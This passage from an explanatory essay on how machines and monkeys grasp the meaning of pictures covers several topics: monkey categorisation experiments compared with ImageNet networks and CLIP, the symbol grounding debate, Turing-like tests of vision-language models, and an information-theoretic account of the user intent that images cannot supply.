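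The monkeys applied most of the rules to new pictures, including pictures of kinds of object they hadn't seen in training. They also sorted cartoons and black silhouettes fairly well as animate or inanimate, so they weren't relying only on faces or natural textures. The monkeys learned more slowly when the researchers assigned pictures to the boxes at random, which suggests they had not simply memorised the pictures in the other tasks.

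Two rules defeated them. One separated things related to fire, such as lighters and fire engines, from things related to water, such as hoses and bathtubs. The other separated objects from Eastern cultures, such as Chinese lanterns and chopsticks, from Western ones, such as crowns and violins. The table gives accuracy on new pictures, where guessing would score 50%:

| Rule | Monkeys | Networks trained on ImageNet | People |
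|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, natural or artificial, mammal or other animal | 75–93% | Over 90% | Nearly perfect |
| Related to fire or to water | 46–64% | 53–75% | Nearly perfect |
| Western or Eastern | About 50% | 46–60% | Nearly perfect |

By the last day of training, the monkeys correctly classified 88% of the familiar Western and Eastern pictures. They had evidently learned which category each of those pictures belonged to, but nothing that helped them classify new ones.

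CLIP, which learned from captions, did better than chance on both difficult rules. Across all the tasks, people's results were most like those of CLIP and SigLIP 2, another network trained on captions, while the monkeys' results were most like those of networks trained without captions. These results fit the idea that language gives people categories they couldn't easily get from looking.

However, the networks differed in more than their use of captions. CLIP trained on over 300 times as many images as the ImageNet networks, and those images probably included far more lanterns and violins. Most of the networks trained without captions also learned from labels that people had given ImageNet's images. A fairer comparison would train two networks on the same photographs and give only one of them the captions.

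The monkeys' failures are similarly ambiguous, because the people in the study had grown up with chopsticks and had probably seen many violins, while the monkeys had spent their lives in a laboratory. Wang asks whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural rules. It's also unclear whether the monkeys had any notion of being alive, or had only learned which visual patterns go with which box.

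The results show that some abstract-sounding categories have a visual basis. Animals share many features of form that stoves and keys lack, so a learner can discover the difference from pictures alone. A lighter and a fire engine look nothing alike. They are connected by fire, which the researchers deliberately left out of the pictures. A monkey that had watched people use lighters might have learned the connection by looking, though not from these photographs. Other images can therefore show a meaning that one image lacks.

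### Does a program that names fire know what fire is?

CLIP can often put the lighter with the fire engine, but that may not mean it understands what either is for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a general form of this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared a program that only handles symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where definitions lead only to more Chinese words and never to the things those words refer to.

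Harnad's solution was that some words have to get their meaning from the ability to pick out things with the senses, and other words can then be defined using these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and has read that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra at first sight.

Networks trained on images and captions seem to provide this link, since they connect the word "horse" to how horses look. This is close to Harnad's own proposal that neural networks could learn to connect names with sensory input.

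In the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for matching Chinese characters so well that people outside the room think he understands Chinese. Searle argued that adding a camera wouldn't help him understand, because its signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. The same argument applies to CLIP, since pixel values are numbers. Harnad, however, thought sensing differed from handling symbols because it depends physically on what is in front of the sensor.

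Even if captions ground words, they may do so only partly. A caption connects "scale" with the look of a scale, but not with what happens when someone steps on it. People can learn that by weighing themselves, but a model learns it mostly from other sentences, which explain words with more words, as a dictionary does. A model also may not use the connections it has learned between words and images. The models that registered a dog's fifth leg internally still answered "four".

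Alan Turing had suggested in 1950 that a test should replace such arguments. In his imitation game, a judge holds typed conversations and has to work out which partner is the machine. If the judge can't, we have little reason to deny that the machine understands, since we also judge people's understanding by their behaviour. In a visual version, the judge could ask any question about any picture, including whether it is funny.

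The philosopher Ned Block objected that a machine could pass a test of understanding without any thought, by looking up every answer in an enormous table. Nobody could build such a table for pictures, because even at 32 by 32 pixels there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images, a number with about 7,400 digits. A real program that answers new questions about new pictures must therefore work some other way. Block's objection still shows that the right behaviour doesn't logically guarantee understanding.

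As a compromise, Harnad kept behaviour as the test but required much more of it. His "Total Turing Test" requires a machine to see, move and handle objects as well as talk. It would have to find the scale, step on it and notice the foot. Vision-language models that only answer questions haven't been tested this way, so their answers can't settle the dispute by Harnad's standard. For someone searching a picture library, the dispute matters less than whether the answers change when the facts in the picture change, which researchers can test directly.

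### Passing as human

Imitation is nevertheless something researchers can measure, and Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, did so on a large scale. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. In most of the tests, a judge saw a single answer and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues' *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the results for each task:

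| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming a picture's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63% | 50% | 57% |

An average of 50% would mean judges couldn't distinguish people from machines at all, so the machines came close to passing every task. Many of the models were old and built for one purpose. For GPT-4o, which did all six tasks, the averages ranged from 44% to 56%.

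The captioning test comes closest to testing what a picture means, but its instructions excluded much of that meaning. The people writing captions were told not to name anyone, mention what might have happened before or afterwards, or describe what someone in the picture might say. Under these rules, "a man in a suit puts his foot on a scale behind another man" would be a good caption for the Obama photograph, so a model could pass without understanding the joke.

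Judges may also have been responding to style instead of content. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the captions. It correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, far better than the human judges did. The mach­ines' captions therefore differed from people's in ways that most judges missed.

The eye-movement test was weaker still. As a check, the researchers placed recorded eye movements over the wrong pictures, and the judges did no better than chance. If people can't tell whether eye movements fit a picture, fooling them with eye movements proves little about how a machine interprets the picture.

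A machine can also pass as human without being correct. If people and a machine both mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, the machine has imitated them well but is wrong. In one example, GPT-4 described a picture accurately but left out why people found it striking. Zhang and colleagues don't present their tests as a measure of intelligence, and their results support this caution. Passing would show that a particular group of judges couldn't identify the machine from a particular kind of answer, but not that the machine had reached the answer the way a person would or could explain the picture in response to a follow-up question.

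Failing can be just as uninformative as passing. In a live version of the conversation task, judges identified GPT-3.5 every time, but sometimes because it declined a question or announced that it was an AI program. Newer models do much better. *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* (Bradley, 2026) reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That test was a conversation, so the result provides no evidence about pictures. *Beyond the Turing Test* (CHIA, 2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, describes a *Science* article that calls for measuring AI by something other than its ability to imitate or replace people.

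### What only the user can supply

A program that imitated people perfectly wouldn't close the semantic gap either, because people can't tell from a picture alone what a stranger is searching for. Suppose ten users each search with the Obama photograph. Six want other pictures of Obama joking, three want pictures of Nicholson, and one wants pictures of people weighing themselves. All ten submit the same image, so a librarian or a program with no other information can guess correctly for at most six of them.

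Information theory gives the size of what is missing. With probabilities p of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the uncertainty about a user's purpose is

−Σ p · log₂ p ≈ 1.30 bits

The data processing inequality implies that no calculation on the photograph can reduce this uncertainty, whether it is a colour count or a network with billions of weights. Asking the user "Do you want pictures of Obama?" would reduce it by about 0.97 bits on average, because six users would answer yes and four would answer no.

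A program could improve its guesses by using a person's earlier searches, or by learning from other users that most people who send this picture are looking for Obama. But that information comes from people's behaviour, not from the image.

The user's situation differs from the other things that lie outside a picture because it may change from one search to the next. How scales work, what a president does and what a lantern means in China are the same for every search, so a network can learn them in advance from other images and from text. But no feature computed from the image alone can supply the last part of the original definition, the "user in a given situation". For example, Nicholson himself might look for the photograph as a souvenir of a day at work, and a program would have to know who was searching to take that into account.
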